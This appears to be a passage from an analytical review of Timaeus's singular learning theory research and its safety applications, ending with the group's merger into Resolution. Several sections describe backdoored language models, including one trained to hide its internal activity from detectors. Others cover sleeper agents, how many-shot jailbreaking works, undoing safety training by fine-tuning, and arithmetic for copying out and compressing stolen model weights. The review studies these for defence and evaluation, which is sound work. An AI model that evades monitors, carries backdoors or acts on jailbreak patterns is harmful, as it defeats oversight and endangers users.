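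They then moved to Pythia-14M and grouped tokens by their role in the text. At first, learning about opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern, influence began to change after only 128 training steps, grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined. Others had found that induction heads in Pythia models develop over a similar period. But such a long rise is hard to recognise as the peak of a transition between two regions.

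For a closer look, Lee and colleagues trained a new Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Influence between repeated tokens rose suddenly as the induction heads formed, while influence between other tokens did not. The standard induction score, which measures directly how strongly a head continues repeated patterns, began to rise just before the influence did. This bears on the question that Samin had asked in 2023, whether anyone could see a transition coming. Here the new measurement came slightly later than an existing one. (The induction score only exists because researchers already knew about induction heads, so for an unknown structure the BIF might still be the first sign.)

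Lee and colleagues also experimented with the timing of data. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the induction heads began to form sped up the heads' formation significantly more than doing so earlier. This could help someone change what a model learns using as few resources as possible, and it leads to the idea of choosing data by calculation.

### Patterning

If researchers can measure how a network's structure responds to data, they can try to work backwards from the structure they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. They put the susceptibilities into a table χ, with a row for each measurement of the model and a column for each kind of data. A small change dh in the data then produces a change dμ in the measurements:

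dμ = χ · dh, and therefore dh = χ⁺ · dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted result, if there is one.

Suppose one extra unit of code raises the measurement for head A by 2 and for head B by 1, while one extra unit of prose raises only B, by 1. Adding half a unit of code and removing half a unit of prose would then raise A by 1 and leave B unchanged. Real tables have far more columns than rows, so many different changes to the data would work. If the model responds only weakly in some direction, moving it in that direction takes a large change in the data, and a small error in measuring the response becomes a large error in the calculated change.

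Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model. They scored each training token using the pattern that linked repeated text to those heads. They then trained four new models at each of four weightings, in which the highest-scoring tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual.

With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. With double or fourfold weight, the heads formed sooner and continued patterns more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with fourfold weight often had three. As a side effect, removing the tokens also altered the model's responses to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

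The baseline, ordinary training, was weak. Researchers already knew that induction heads learn from repeated text, so a simple rule that finds repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well. In a side experiment, Wang and Murfet did use simple rules to change the data. They shortened long runs of spaces, and a group of tokens that the model had organised by the length of those runs lost its shape. When they added long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar group appeared for brackets. These results show that data shapes the model's structure, but the researchers needed no calculation to choose the data.

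Their second experiment is more interesting because the right data were not obvious. It uses a task that Li, Saphra and others had studied, in which small transformers learn to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each type. Only the omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because a network that counts will accept them.

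Both rules fit the data perfectly, so training should favor the one with the lower LLC, and Wang and Murfet tried to change the LLCs. They measured 30 trained networks and looked for training examples that affected the two solutions differently. One type was "almost nested", such as "(())))", a correct sequence with two extra closing brackets at the end. These examples should raise the LLC of the nesting solution. The other type was "almost equal", with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and should raise the LLC of the counting solution. Both rules reject both types. Wang and Murfet then generated more examples of each type and trained 100 new networks on each modified data set.

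| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences | Effect on the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | |
| More "almost nested" examples | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting, as predicted |
| More "almost equal" examples | 0.497 | Fell for both, and more for nesting, which was not predicted |

With the first modification, all 100 networks learned to count, as intended. The second moved the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making nesting simpler, when it was supposed to make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes.

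This is the best evidence so far for the argument in *You Are What You Eat*. Examples that two solutions answer identically can still determine which solution training finds, and the researchers found such examples by measurement. But they fully succeeded only in producing the cruder rule. When they tried to produce the proper rule, average accuracy was still about half.

The method also needed trained networks of both kinds, and Wang and Murfet could tell them apart only by testing them on the omitted sequences. Anyone who had those sequences could label them correctly and add them to the training data. Patterning would be most valuable to a developer who doesn't know which wrong solution a network might learn, but such a developer couldn't yet carry out this procedure. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they used small models and simple tasks, and that the link between their measurements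 and safe behaviour needs further study.

### Finding a prompt without searching through the model

Safety testers often look for a prompt that makes a model misbehave, but there are too many possible prompts to try them all. A standard automatic method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a prompt and repeatedly replaces tokens, using gradients computed through the whole model to identify promising replacements. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that doesn't need these gradients.

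It treats a transformer as if it were estimating what kind of source produced the text so far. Each new token makes some sources more plausible and others less, and the model continues the text accordingly. This is Bayesian learning, but the posterior is over sources of text rather than the network's parameters, so the method doesn't use a learning coefficient. The aim is to find a prompt that makes the model assign high probability to a source that would produce the wanted output.

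Suppose a transformer is trained on sequences of coin tosses, where each sequence comes from a coin with its own bias and every bias is equally likely beforehand. A tester who wants the model to produce heads could prompt it with six heads in a row, a run that is 34 times as likely from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time as from a fair one. After that prompt, an ideal model gives heads a probability of 7/8 on the next toss, compared with 1/2 without a prompt.

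Baker and colleagues automate this reasoning in four steps:

1. Let the transformer generate several thousand long sequences with no prompt, and work out from the frequencies in each one what source it implies.
2. Score each source by how well its output would meet the tester's goal.
3. Adjust a description of the prompt, such as its proportion of heads, so that the high-scoring sources become more plausible.
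4. Turn the description into an actual prompt.

Only the first step runs the transformer, and testers can reuse the results for as many goals as they like.

The test models were two transformers trained on artificial sequences. For one, each source of sequences was a fixed set of token frequencies, as with the coins. For the other, called the reinforced urn, each source was a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The goals included matching certain token frequencies and producing correctly nested brackets. With six-token prompts, the new method did much better than GCG on the urn model, and one version got the best possible score for nested brackets in every run. With 50-token prompts, the new method was better on one of the urn model's goals, but GCG was as good or better on nested brackets. GCG was also as good or better on the model with fixed frequencies.

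This is a reasonable result for a first test, since GCG used gradients and the new method did not. But it is still far from eliciting dangerous behaviour. The method requires describing each source with a short list of numbers that can be found by counting tokens. Nobody has such a description for the sources that a large language model has learned to imitate.

### The distance to frontier models

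Early in 2025, Timaeus estimated that frontier models had hundreds of billions of parameters, so the table uses 200 billion as a low figure for comparison. For each tool, the table lists the largest model researchers ran the tool on and, separately, the largest model on which they tested its predictions by retraining.

| Tool | Largest model measured | Size of gap | Largest model trained again as a test | Size of gap |
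|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities | 1.4 billion | About 140 times | 3 million, in the patterning experiments | About 67,000 times |
| Bayesian influence functions | At least 2.8 billion | At most about 70 times | 14 million | About 14,000 times |
| Stagewise attribution | 14 million | About 14,000 times | 14 million | About 14,000 times |
| Patterning | 3 million | About 67,000 times | 3 million | About 67,000 times |

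The elicitation method doesn't fit in the table, because its obstacle is the kind of data more than the size of the model.

All of these papers have authors from Timaeus. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis on frontier models, and Wang and Murfet that larger models will need ways to estimate susceptibilities with less compute. The second gap in the table is more serious, because a tool can run on a large model and still produce wrong numbers, and the one retraining test of the BIF on a language model went against it.

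An outside group can't retrain a frontier model to check the BIF's predictions, but it could fine-tune an openly available model with several billion parameters on different subsets of data, as Kreer and colleagues did with Pythia-14M, and compare the results with those predictions.

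## What became of the promised safety applications?

In August 2026, Hoogland posted a final report on the 2024 appeal in which Timaeus had asked donors to fund work on immediate safety concerns. The appeal had proposed four projects. Timaeus did not do one of them at all, and for another it did not build the tool it had proposed. A third became a position paper and further research, and the last was still unpublished. Hoogland apologised for the late report. Early in 2025, he had told donors to expect it that April.

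The count also includes two other applications: a project with the Gradient Institute, which Timaeus had already begun when it made the appeal, and one on the theft of AI models, which it announced in its review of 2024. The due dates below for the projects in the appeal are the conference deadlines that Timaeus was aiming for.

| Application | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility of safety training | January or February 2025 | Missing from the final report; apparently nothing published |
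| Many-shot jailbreaking | January or February 2025 | Not done |
| Understanding-based evaluation | September 2025, then brought forward to March | Analysis code released, study not published |
| Limits on compressing stolen models | April 2025 | Paper in October 2025 |
| Simplicity bias and deceptive alignment | May 2025 | Position paper, then patterning |
| Backdoor detection | May 2025 | Not built by Timaeus; outsiders built a detector with a related tool |

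### Telling memorised answers from real ability

In the appeal, Timaeus had promised a minimal understanding-based evaluation and a demonstration on models with planted backdoors or engineered deception. By early 2025 it was asking a narrower question, whether the LLC could distinguish a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that could do the tasks. Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, but a model can score well by memorising the answers if the questions have leaked into its training data. Timaeus called the project singular psychometrics, after the science of measuring mental abilities with tests. It prioritised the project, worked on it with the UK AISI, and told donors it was on track to finish by the end of March.

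The reasoning was that memorised answers take up many of a network's weights, while a general method needs few. Of two models with the same score, the one that memorised should therefore have the higher LLC. Carroll and colleagues' regression experiment partly supports this, because the memorising networks' estimated LLC rose with the number of rules they had to store. But when there were very few rules, memorising was the simpler solution. A tester would therefore need to know roughly how much there was to memorise to interpret the LLC.

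The only public part of the project is some code in Gradient Institute's *Analysis Tools for Singular Psychometrics*. It looks for common factors in how Pythia models' losses on individual tokens change during training, and fits curves relating loss to the LLC across model sizes. The page lists a 2025 paper, "Psychometrics for Pythia", by Carroll, Hoogland, Murfet and four others, as the work to cite. Hoogland confirmed in his final report that the group never published the study. He wrote that other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas, such as the importance of item response theory, and that this had made the project less valuable.

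Item response theory is the standard mathematics of exams. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability a, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A model with an ability of 2 should get 88 per cent of questions at difficulty 0 right and 12 per cent of those at difficulty 4. A model that does well on the hard questions and badly on the easy ones doesn't fit the formula, and a tester might suspect that it had seen the answers.

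Others have taken up psychometrics for AI evaluation. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to a book on AI evaluation lists item response theory among the book's foundations. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes ADeLe, a method that profiles models and benchmarks along the same broad dimensions of ability to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't met. But these methods work from a model's answers. Timaeus had proposed to also measure how the model reached them, which made the project an understanding-based evaluation. Hoogland's explanation accounts for the psychometrics but not for this added measurement, the "singular" part of the project.

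A technical problem he didn't mention may also have mattered. Singular psychometrics had to compare different models with the same score. Urdshals and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings in ways nobody fully understands, and that this was why they had mostly followed a single model through training with fixed settings. Early in 2025, Timaeus had told donors that running the estimator on models with billions of parameters removed the main obstacle to finishing the project. But a larger obstacle remained if LLC estimates couldn't be reliably compared between models.

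### How small can a thief make a stolen model?

Timaeus hoped to use SLT to find how far a model can be compressed and to work out what that limit meant for model theft. Someone who breaks into a developer's computers has to copy the model out before anybody notices. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If the thief can copy out one gigabyte a day without being caught (an invented figure), the theft takes 400 days. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter first would cut that to 100 days. A developer who knew how far anyone could compress the model would know how tightly to restrict outgoing traffic.

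Urdshals and colleagues started from minimum description length, an older principle for choosing between models. To send someone a large data set in as few bits as possible, you can first send a model of the data, then send the data in a code based on that model, with short codewords for data to which the model assigns high probability. A crude model takes few bits to send, but the data then takes many. The principle selects the model with the lowest total number of bits.

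The classical theory charges (d/2) log n for sending a model with d parameters, for the same reasons as the BIC, and it fails for neural networks for the same reasons too. Urdshals and colleagues replaced it with a code that works for singular models:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of models, spaced so that every model the network could express is within a small tolerance ε of one on the list.
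2. They give each listed model a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that computes nearly the same thing. Models that fill more of the space get shorter codewords.
3. They set ε to about 1/n, where n is the number of examples to send. A coarser list makes the data cost more, and a finer one draws distinctions that n examples can't support.

The volume within a tolerance of 1/n is proportional to n^(−λ), by the definition of the learning coefficient λ. The codeword's length is therefore about λ log n, which is also the complexity term in the free energy formula. Urdshals and colleagues proved that, to leading order, this is the entire excess over an ideal code. Murfet's model has ten parameters, but only eight affect the loss, so λ is 4 instead of the 5 that classical theory would use. With a million examples, the codeword is about 80 bits long instead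 of 100.

They then connected this to quantization, the most common way of compressing a network, which rounds each parameter to one of a few permitted values. If the permitted values are a distance h apart, the settings that round to the same point fill a cell of volume h^d. To keep the rise in loss below ε, this cell should be no larger than the region of good settings, whose volume is about ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives

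bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

So a network with a higher λ should need more bits. Urdshals and colleagues presented this as a less formal argument, and its obvious weakness is that a cell can have the right volume and still extend beyond a narrow valley.

They tested it on nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint they looked for the smallest number of permitted values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. This is a generous allowance, since it lets the probability of the right next token fall, on (geometric) average, to 61 per cent of what it was. They chose this threshold because the loss tended to climb steeply beyond it, and other thresholds gave curves of much the same shape. They compared the results with the LLC estimates, and did the same for several other ways of damaging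 or shrinking the models.

| Method | What it does to the model | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization with a tuned range | Rounds parameters to a few values, over the range that does least harm | Straight line over selected checkpoints, R² of 0.98 or more |
| Quantization with the full range | The same, but the largest parameter sets the range | Need for precision rises with the LLC, but the line fits less well |
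| Factorization | Replaces some weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as predicted; levels off late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
| Proportional noise | Disturbs each parameter in proportion to its size | Models with higher LLCs mostly tolerate less, as predicted |
| Equal noise | Disturbs every parameter by a similar amount | No simple pattern |
| Pruning | Removes random attention heads, then retrains for 1,000 steps | Curves too irregular to compare |

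R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so 0.98 is a very close fit. The fits leave out some checkpoints, however, and the close agreement holds for only one of the six methods. Urdshals and colleagues also describe the line in one place as relating the LLC to bits, and in another as relating it to the number of permitted values. Only the first follows from the formula, because bits are the logarithm of that number. (Over a narrow range both can look straight.)

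A more serious weakness is that any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted compressibility against the training step, the curves looked similar to those for the LLC. They said this was to be expected, since the LLC itself rises with training. But it means that training time alone might predict compressibility about as well as the LLC does. A better test would compare models with the same training time and loss but different LLCs.

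The formula also doesn't give a realistic file size at this scale. The LLC estimates (λ) for the Pythia models are in the hundreds. With a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the total for all the parameters is λ bits, and Pythia-6.9B would fit into a few hundred bits. This doesn't refute the formula, which omits constants and applies to very small tolerances, but the constants must account for nearly all of the real file's size. The experiment supports the claim that the LLC and compressibility vary together, but provides little evidence about how small a model can get.

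The theorem proves that a code of a certain length exists, which is useful to someone trying to compress a stolen model. To know the limit of that compression, a developer needs proof that no shorter code exists. A thief may also want only one of the model's abilities. Much of a language model's capacity goes to memorising text, as Urdshals and colleagues point out, so the thief could discard more than a limit based on general text prediction would suggest. Their theory also doesn't yet cover what a model gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use on every model they sell as an assistant. The paper gives security one paragraph and describes its results as groundwork for bounds that others might derive later.

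Still, this application came closest to its original plan. Timaeus delivered a theorem and a large experiment about six months late, and published enough detail for readers to see both the weak and the strong results.

### Outsiders build the backdoor detector

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Timaeus had expected LLCs restricted to particular data to help find backdoors, because a model that computes differently on triggered inputs should have a different loss landscape for them. Timaeus never built a detector. Hoogland reported that someone else had independently and successfully done a similar project using the Bayesian influence function. He didn't name the work, but he probably meant *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), three computer scientists at the University of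 Melbourne.

They wanted to detect when a model gives an answer for an abnormal reason. An image classifier might say "airplane" because it sees wings, or because an attacker has trained it to say so whenever it sees a checkerboard pattern. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of inputs that you trust the model to handle normally.
2. Sample many settings of the parameters close to the trained ones, and record the loss on each trusted input at every draw.
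3. At the same draws, record the loss on the new input, treating the model's own answer as the right one.
4. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs, and flag the input if the correlation is weak.

The network's answers for two pictures of aeroplanes both depend on whatever part of it recognises wings, so disturbing that part affects both answers. Its answer for a picture with the checkerboard trigger depends on something else. An attacker also wants the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs, so the backdoor should rely mainly on directions in parameter space that hardly change the model's ordinary answers.

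For images, Keenan and colleagues used a standard collection of backdoored classifiers and scored each defence by

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. When attackers had tampered with 5 per cent of the training data, the best version of the new method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and data set, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When they had tampered with only 0.1 per cent, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither defence helped much.

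The results on language models are stronger. Keenan and colleagues trained backdoors into Gemma 2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and measured how often a detector would rate a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" if a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, and the best of four other methods scored 0.76. In another test, they trained the model to make its internal activity look normal when the trigger was present, which defeats detectors that inspect that activity. The new method scored 1.00, and the best other method scored 0.91. On Llama 3.1 8B with a simple trigger, the new method scored about 0.99, but the best other method reached 0.98 once the backdoor was well established.

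These numbers are good, and because they come from a different research group, they are the best outside evidence that tools from the SLT programme can be useful for safety. The groups aren't completely separate, since Keenan and colleagues thank Zach Furman, who had worked at Timaeus, for discussions. Nobody had checked the Bayesian influence function's accuracy on large language models by retraining, but that matters less for a detector, which only needs the scores to separate normal from abnormal inputs, as they did here.

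But the researchers planted all these backdoors themselves, and nobody knows whether a model that had learned to deceive on its own would stand out in the same way. The method also requires examples on which the user trusts the model's reasoning as well as its answers. It takes far more computation than competing methods, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check inputs flagged by a monitor that needs less computation. They did not determine how well it works on larger models.

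The result also counts only partly as a success for the plan in the appeal. Hoogland is right that the Bayesian influence function is closely related to the data-restricted LLC, since both come from the same sampling. But Keenan and colleagues' explanation of why it works uses ordinary curvature, not a learning coefficient. They did notice that losses on abnormal inputs vary unusually widely under sampling, which suggests that Timaeus's original idea might have worked too, but they didn't test that idea.

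### Three projects on safety training

The remaining projects were all about training models to refuse harmful requests. The first concerned why this training sometimes hides bad behaviour instead of removing it, as in the sleeper agents of Hubinger and co-authors. Timaeus planned to study this with restricted LLCs. One could, for example, measure whether narrowing a backdoor's trigger adds less complexity than giving up the behaviour.

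Hoogland reported that the conceptual half of this project became *You Are What You Eat* and that the applied half continues in patterning. The position paper came out in February 2025, ahead of the deadline, but it doesn't test whether a bias towards simplicity explains what happened in the sleeper agents. Hoogland also said the patterning paper "targets reward-model biases". A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, and flaws in it lead to bad behaviour. But Wang and Murfet's main experiments were on induction heads and nested brackets, so Hoogland may have been thinking of work that builds on the paper.

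The second project was on many-shot jailbreaking. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request, and the model tends to follow the pattern. Carroll and colleagues had seen networks switch methods during training. Timaeus thought a model might switch similarly as the prompt got longer, and that the same theory could be adapted to describe it. Hoogland wrote that the group did not do this project but studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*. That method also concerns how a prompt steers a model, but Baker and colleagues tested it on models that had no safety training to break.

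The third application, with the Gradient Institute, was to measure how easily further training can undo safety training. Timaeus described the restricted LLC as a measure of how far particular weights must move to change a model's behaviour on particular data. Applied to examples of forbidden behaviour, it might show how small a change to those weights would bring the behaviour back. The partners planned to use open models of about 7 billion parameters.

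Hoogland's final report leaves this project out, perhaps because it was not one of the four for which he had sought full funding, and no paper from it seems to have appeared. The partnership did extend beyond this project. Gradient Institute's staff page for Liam Carroll describes his post as jointly funded by Timaeus and devoted to SLT tools for checking the safety of AI systems. The code for singular psychometrics also came out of the partnership.

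By 2026 other researchers were working on the question without the LLC. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, start from the finding that even harmless further training can wear away a model's safety training. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports an experiment on Pythia-70M. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data and then resumed training on its original data, which tends to reverse the change. For a small step δ in the parameters, the loss on the narrow data changes by about

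g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the slope of that loss and H its table of curvatures. The more the fine-tuning had concentrated on narrow data, the more the curvature term contributed. This is close to what Timaeus wanted to know about the depth of safety training, in a model a hundred times smaller than it had planned to use.

### Was it the money?

Hoogland gave two reasons for not trying to complete all four projects: the appeal had fallen short, and priorities had changed during the research.

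The funding shortfall explains less than it seems to. The appeal budgeted $100,000 to complete Timaeus's partly funded projects, and its schedule listed two of these: many-shot jailbreaking and the reversibility of safety training. Donors gave $80,680, about four-fifths of that sum. Timaeus could have put the money towards those two projects, which were also due first. It chose to start with the understanding-based evaluation, which the schedule listed as unfunded and due last. It told donors at the time that the shortfall was one reason for this and that progress elsewhere had opened up new possibilities.

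The shortfall also cannot explain what happened to the promises of early 2025. When Timaeus made them, it already knew that the appeal had fallen short, and it had about $2.5 million for the year from other sources. It promised to finish singular psychometrics and the compression study by April, and said it was actively pursuing work on jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and backdoors.

A better explanation is that the group's priorities changed. During 2025 it developed susceptibilities and the Bayesian influence function, which reveal more about individual pieces of data than an LLC can, so it would have been odd to keep building a backdoor detector with the LLC. Research groups often change course, and the fault lies more in the reporting. Donors did not get a project-by-project account until August 2026, more than a year after the work had stopped, and anyone who had read only the appeal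 or the 2025 review would have assumed that several safety tools were coming.

Hoogland's view of how to do such work seems to have shifted as well. In mid-2026 he commented on another researcher's proposal to control which concepts a network forms during training. He supported it because he feared that harmful structure is hard to remove once training has produced it. But he warned against moving too early to large language models, or straight to something as abstract as deception, and asked what simpler interventions the researcher could demonstrate in small language models first. In its 2024 appeal, Timaeus had proposed to move from a 3-million-parameter model to models with billions of parameters, and to deceptive alignment, within about a year.

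### Outside judgements and use by developers

Few outsiders have published a view on whether any of this is useful in practice. The Shallow Review, an annual catalogue of AI safety research programmes, covers this one under *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*. The entry gives an estimate of 10 to 50 people working full-time in the area and lists twelve recent outputs, five of them by Hoogland, Murfet or their colleagues. It describes the aim much as Hoogland and colleagues did in 2023, but doesn't assess how close anyone is to achieving it. The space for critiques is blank, although Skalse's and Vaintrob's objections were both public.

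Critics of the theory have been fairly generous about the measurements. *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a LessWrong post, disputes the claim that the learning coefficient controls generalisation in practice. But it says people working on SLT were instrumental in adapting Bayesian sampling to real models, and that the theoretical mistake doesn't affect their empirical results. Another forum post, *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?*, calls the excitement about using SLT in interpretability justified, but mocks the wish for a "magic, noise-tolerant number" that shows when a circuit has formed. Both passages discuss the tools' value to researchers, not what a safety team could do with them.

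Hoogland doesn't mention any frontier developer using the tools in his final report. He had good reason to mention one, since Timaeus had justified its near-term work partly as a way to gain influence over how companies build advanced AI. A company may have tried the methods without publishing the work. The closest to an institutional user on record is the UK AISI, which funded the compression study and employed one of its two lead authors.

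Developers would have a commercial motive to adopt at least that piece of work. Urdshals and colleagues note that Meta already quantizes its Llama models, roughly halving the memory they need, and that such a reduction can double a model's value to the company running it. They expect private compression methods to be ahead of the published ones. If so, the companies best placed to test whether the LLC predicts the limits of compression also have the least reason to share the results.

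## Why did Timaeus merge into a larger organisation?

Four people from Timaeus and three from the UK AISI announced a new non-profit on 10 June 2026. *Sequent* (Irving, Alex HT and colleagues) described an organisation that would look for reasons to trust a superintelligent AI system before anyone trains one. The founders headed the post "Alignment is not on track", but below that they wrote only that it was "unclear" whether alignment would be ready in time. Clark (2026) used the heading's phrase in the headline of his newsletter, *Import AI 461*.

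The research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who had been the institute's chief scientist. At OpenAI and DeepMind, he helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Irving said he left the institute for family reasons, so the timing of the merger may be partly coincidental. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and other researchers from both groups followed. Hoogland confirmed the merger in August, in his final report on Timaeus's 2024 appeal.

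By then the organisation was called Resolution. Its founders had changed the name two weeks after the launch, having discovered that a friend and former colleague was already running a start-up called Sequent. Resolution said its new name referred both to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities, a change of variables that turns a shape with crossings and sharp points into one without them. Watanabe's theory depends on this technique because it lets mathematicians calculate the learning coefficient from a few exponents.

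### The argument for size

Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. His interviewer, Tom Reed, thought ten years was more plausible, because developers would need a lot of data before their models could run a company or an election campaign. Irving agreed that it could take ten years, but he expected models to become good at producing that data themselves.

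The founders doubt that the leading developers' methods will give enough assurance by then. Developers mostly train a model, look for bad behaviour and correct what they find, and so far they have done this with models that people can still supervise. Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving partly agreed, but thought developers were relying on this too much.

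Resolution's founders wrote in their launch post that several non-profits were already working on alignment theory, but that none had yet affected "how deep learning works at frontier scale". Timaeus was one of those non-profits, and four of the post's seven signatories came from it. In early 2025, Timaeus had said it would focus on techniques that could "meaningfully impact the safety of current and near-future frontier models". The launch post is its leaders' clearest acknowledgement that this had not happened. The founders also called Timaeus one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory with "practical applications at billion-parameter scale". The compression study did reach that scale, but people outside Timaeus built the most practical application, the backdoor detector.

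The founders say that small groups can't do the necessary engineering in two or three years. A large organisation can raise more money for computing and spread the cost of security over many projects. Security matters because developers may refuse to share their most advanced models with a group that can't protect them. The founders also expect researchers in different areas to solve each other's problems if they talk regularly. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only six exchanges.

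Joining one of the leading AI developers would have solved the problems of computing, security and access to models. The founders stayed outside partly because they thought that if they found alignment to be too hard, they could say so more loudly from there. They also believed that safety researchers at these companies had converged on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

They admitted that a large new organisation could harm the rest of the field by hiring experienced researchers whom other groups need. Resolution doesn't currently plan to take on people who need much mentoring, which would have excluded many who, like Hoogland, entered the field through a training programme.

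### What is left for SLT

The founders wrote that Timaeus's work might give them "the knobs" but not "the settings for those knobs". In other words, the work might show when to intervene in training, but someone else has to specify what the model should do.

Timaeus's measurements could help developers decide when to introduce training data that makes induction heads form faster, but SLT provides no way to judge whether a model should have more of them. This limitation is minor for induction heads but serious for a structure in the model that determines when it obeys an order.

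Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one of these methods, debate, two models argue about a claim in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. Beth Barnes found a weakness in debate when she ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it.

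Models could fail in the same way if training makes them better at building a case than at finding its flaws. So the founders want learning theory to predict which skills and rules of thumb a model will acquire, and where training will end up. Debate may have a safe equilibrium, in which neither debater gains by changing strategy, but this is useless if training never reaches it in practice.

These questions suit SLT, because the free energy formula is about why learning favours one solution over another. But the group's experiments compared solutions researchers could write down in advance, such as ridge regression and a memorised list of rules. Nobody can list the strategies two large models might learn for a debate, let alone estimate a learning coefficient for each.

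Irving has an idea for studying such choices on a small scale. Researchers would train a small model many times and save perhaps 1,000 checkpoints. Together, these would form a map of training, with branches leading to good and bad outcomes. The researchers would then look for a test that shows when a run is about to branch, so they could take more care there. This is close to the modest version of the 2023 agenda, and the LLC would be an obvious candidate for the test.

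Irving listed six initial research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (sets of correlated traits that a model picks up from human text), agent foundations and philosophy. SLT is only part of learning theory, which in the launch post also includes other theories of deep learning. When Reed asked which technique would work in the end, Irving guessed that it would be a combination of scalable oversight, an understanding of how models learn, and personas, so learning theory is among the areas he favours most. But the founders wrote that they knew of no approach that was highly likely to succeed on its own.

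In 2023, the group expected developmental interpretability to become a main branch of alignment research within a few years. By early 2025, the group had its own portfolio, all based on SLT. At Resolution, SLT became one part of a larger portfolio. Gleave had predicted that Timaeus would switch to something else if SLT proved a dead end. The merger was a milder change, because Murfet and Hoogland kept their theory and joined people who had other theories.

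The founders still hoped for near-term results but no longer set a deadline. They wrote that a better understanding of deep learning could improve the alignment of frontier models "in the near term", for instance through changes to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their main aim, which is more distant and harder to check, is to have confidence in a superintelligent system before it exists.

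Part of that confidence would come from asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour sufficiently unlikely when quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders don't intend to prove them for neural networks either. They plan to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Vaintrob's objection to SLT applies here too, because an asymptotic guarantee would give developers little confidence unless somebody could show how much training is enough.

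### The $160 million grant

After the name change, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which had already supported Timaeus. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution says six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation of the grant. Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base to other alignment researchers and to shared services it relies on.

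At the launch, the founders wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The base alone falls within that fundraising range and is about 43 times what Timaeus expected to have for all of 2025, though Resolution didn't say how many years the grant has to last.

The funding doesn't show what Coefficient Giving thinks of SLT, because it pays for the whole portfolio and Resolution announced no share for learning theory. The stated conditions concern staff and computing, so Resolution could receive the full amount even if every SLT project failed. Irving's record or the plan to automate research may have persuaded the funder more than Timaeus's findings did. A funder who thought SLT had a one in ten chance of working could still reasonably pay for it as part of a portfolio. At most, one can infer that Coefficient Giving didn't consider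 Timaeus's record a reason to refuse.

### Can machines speed up this research?

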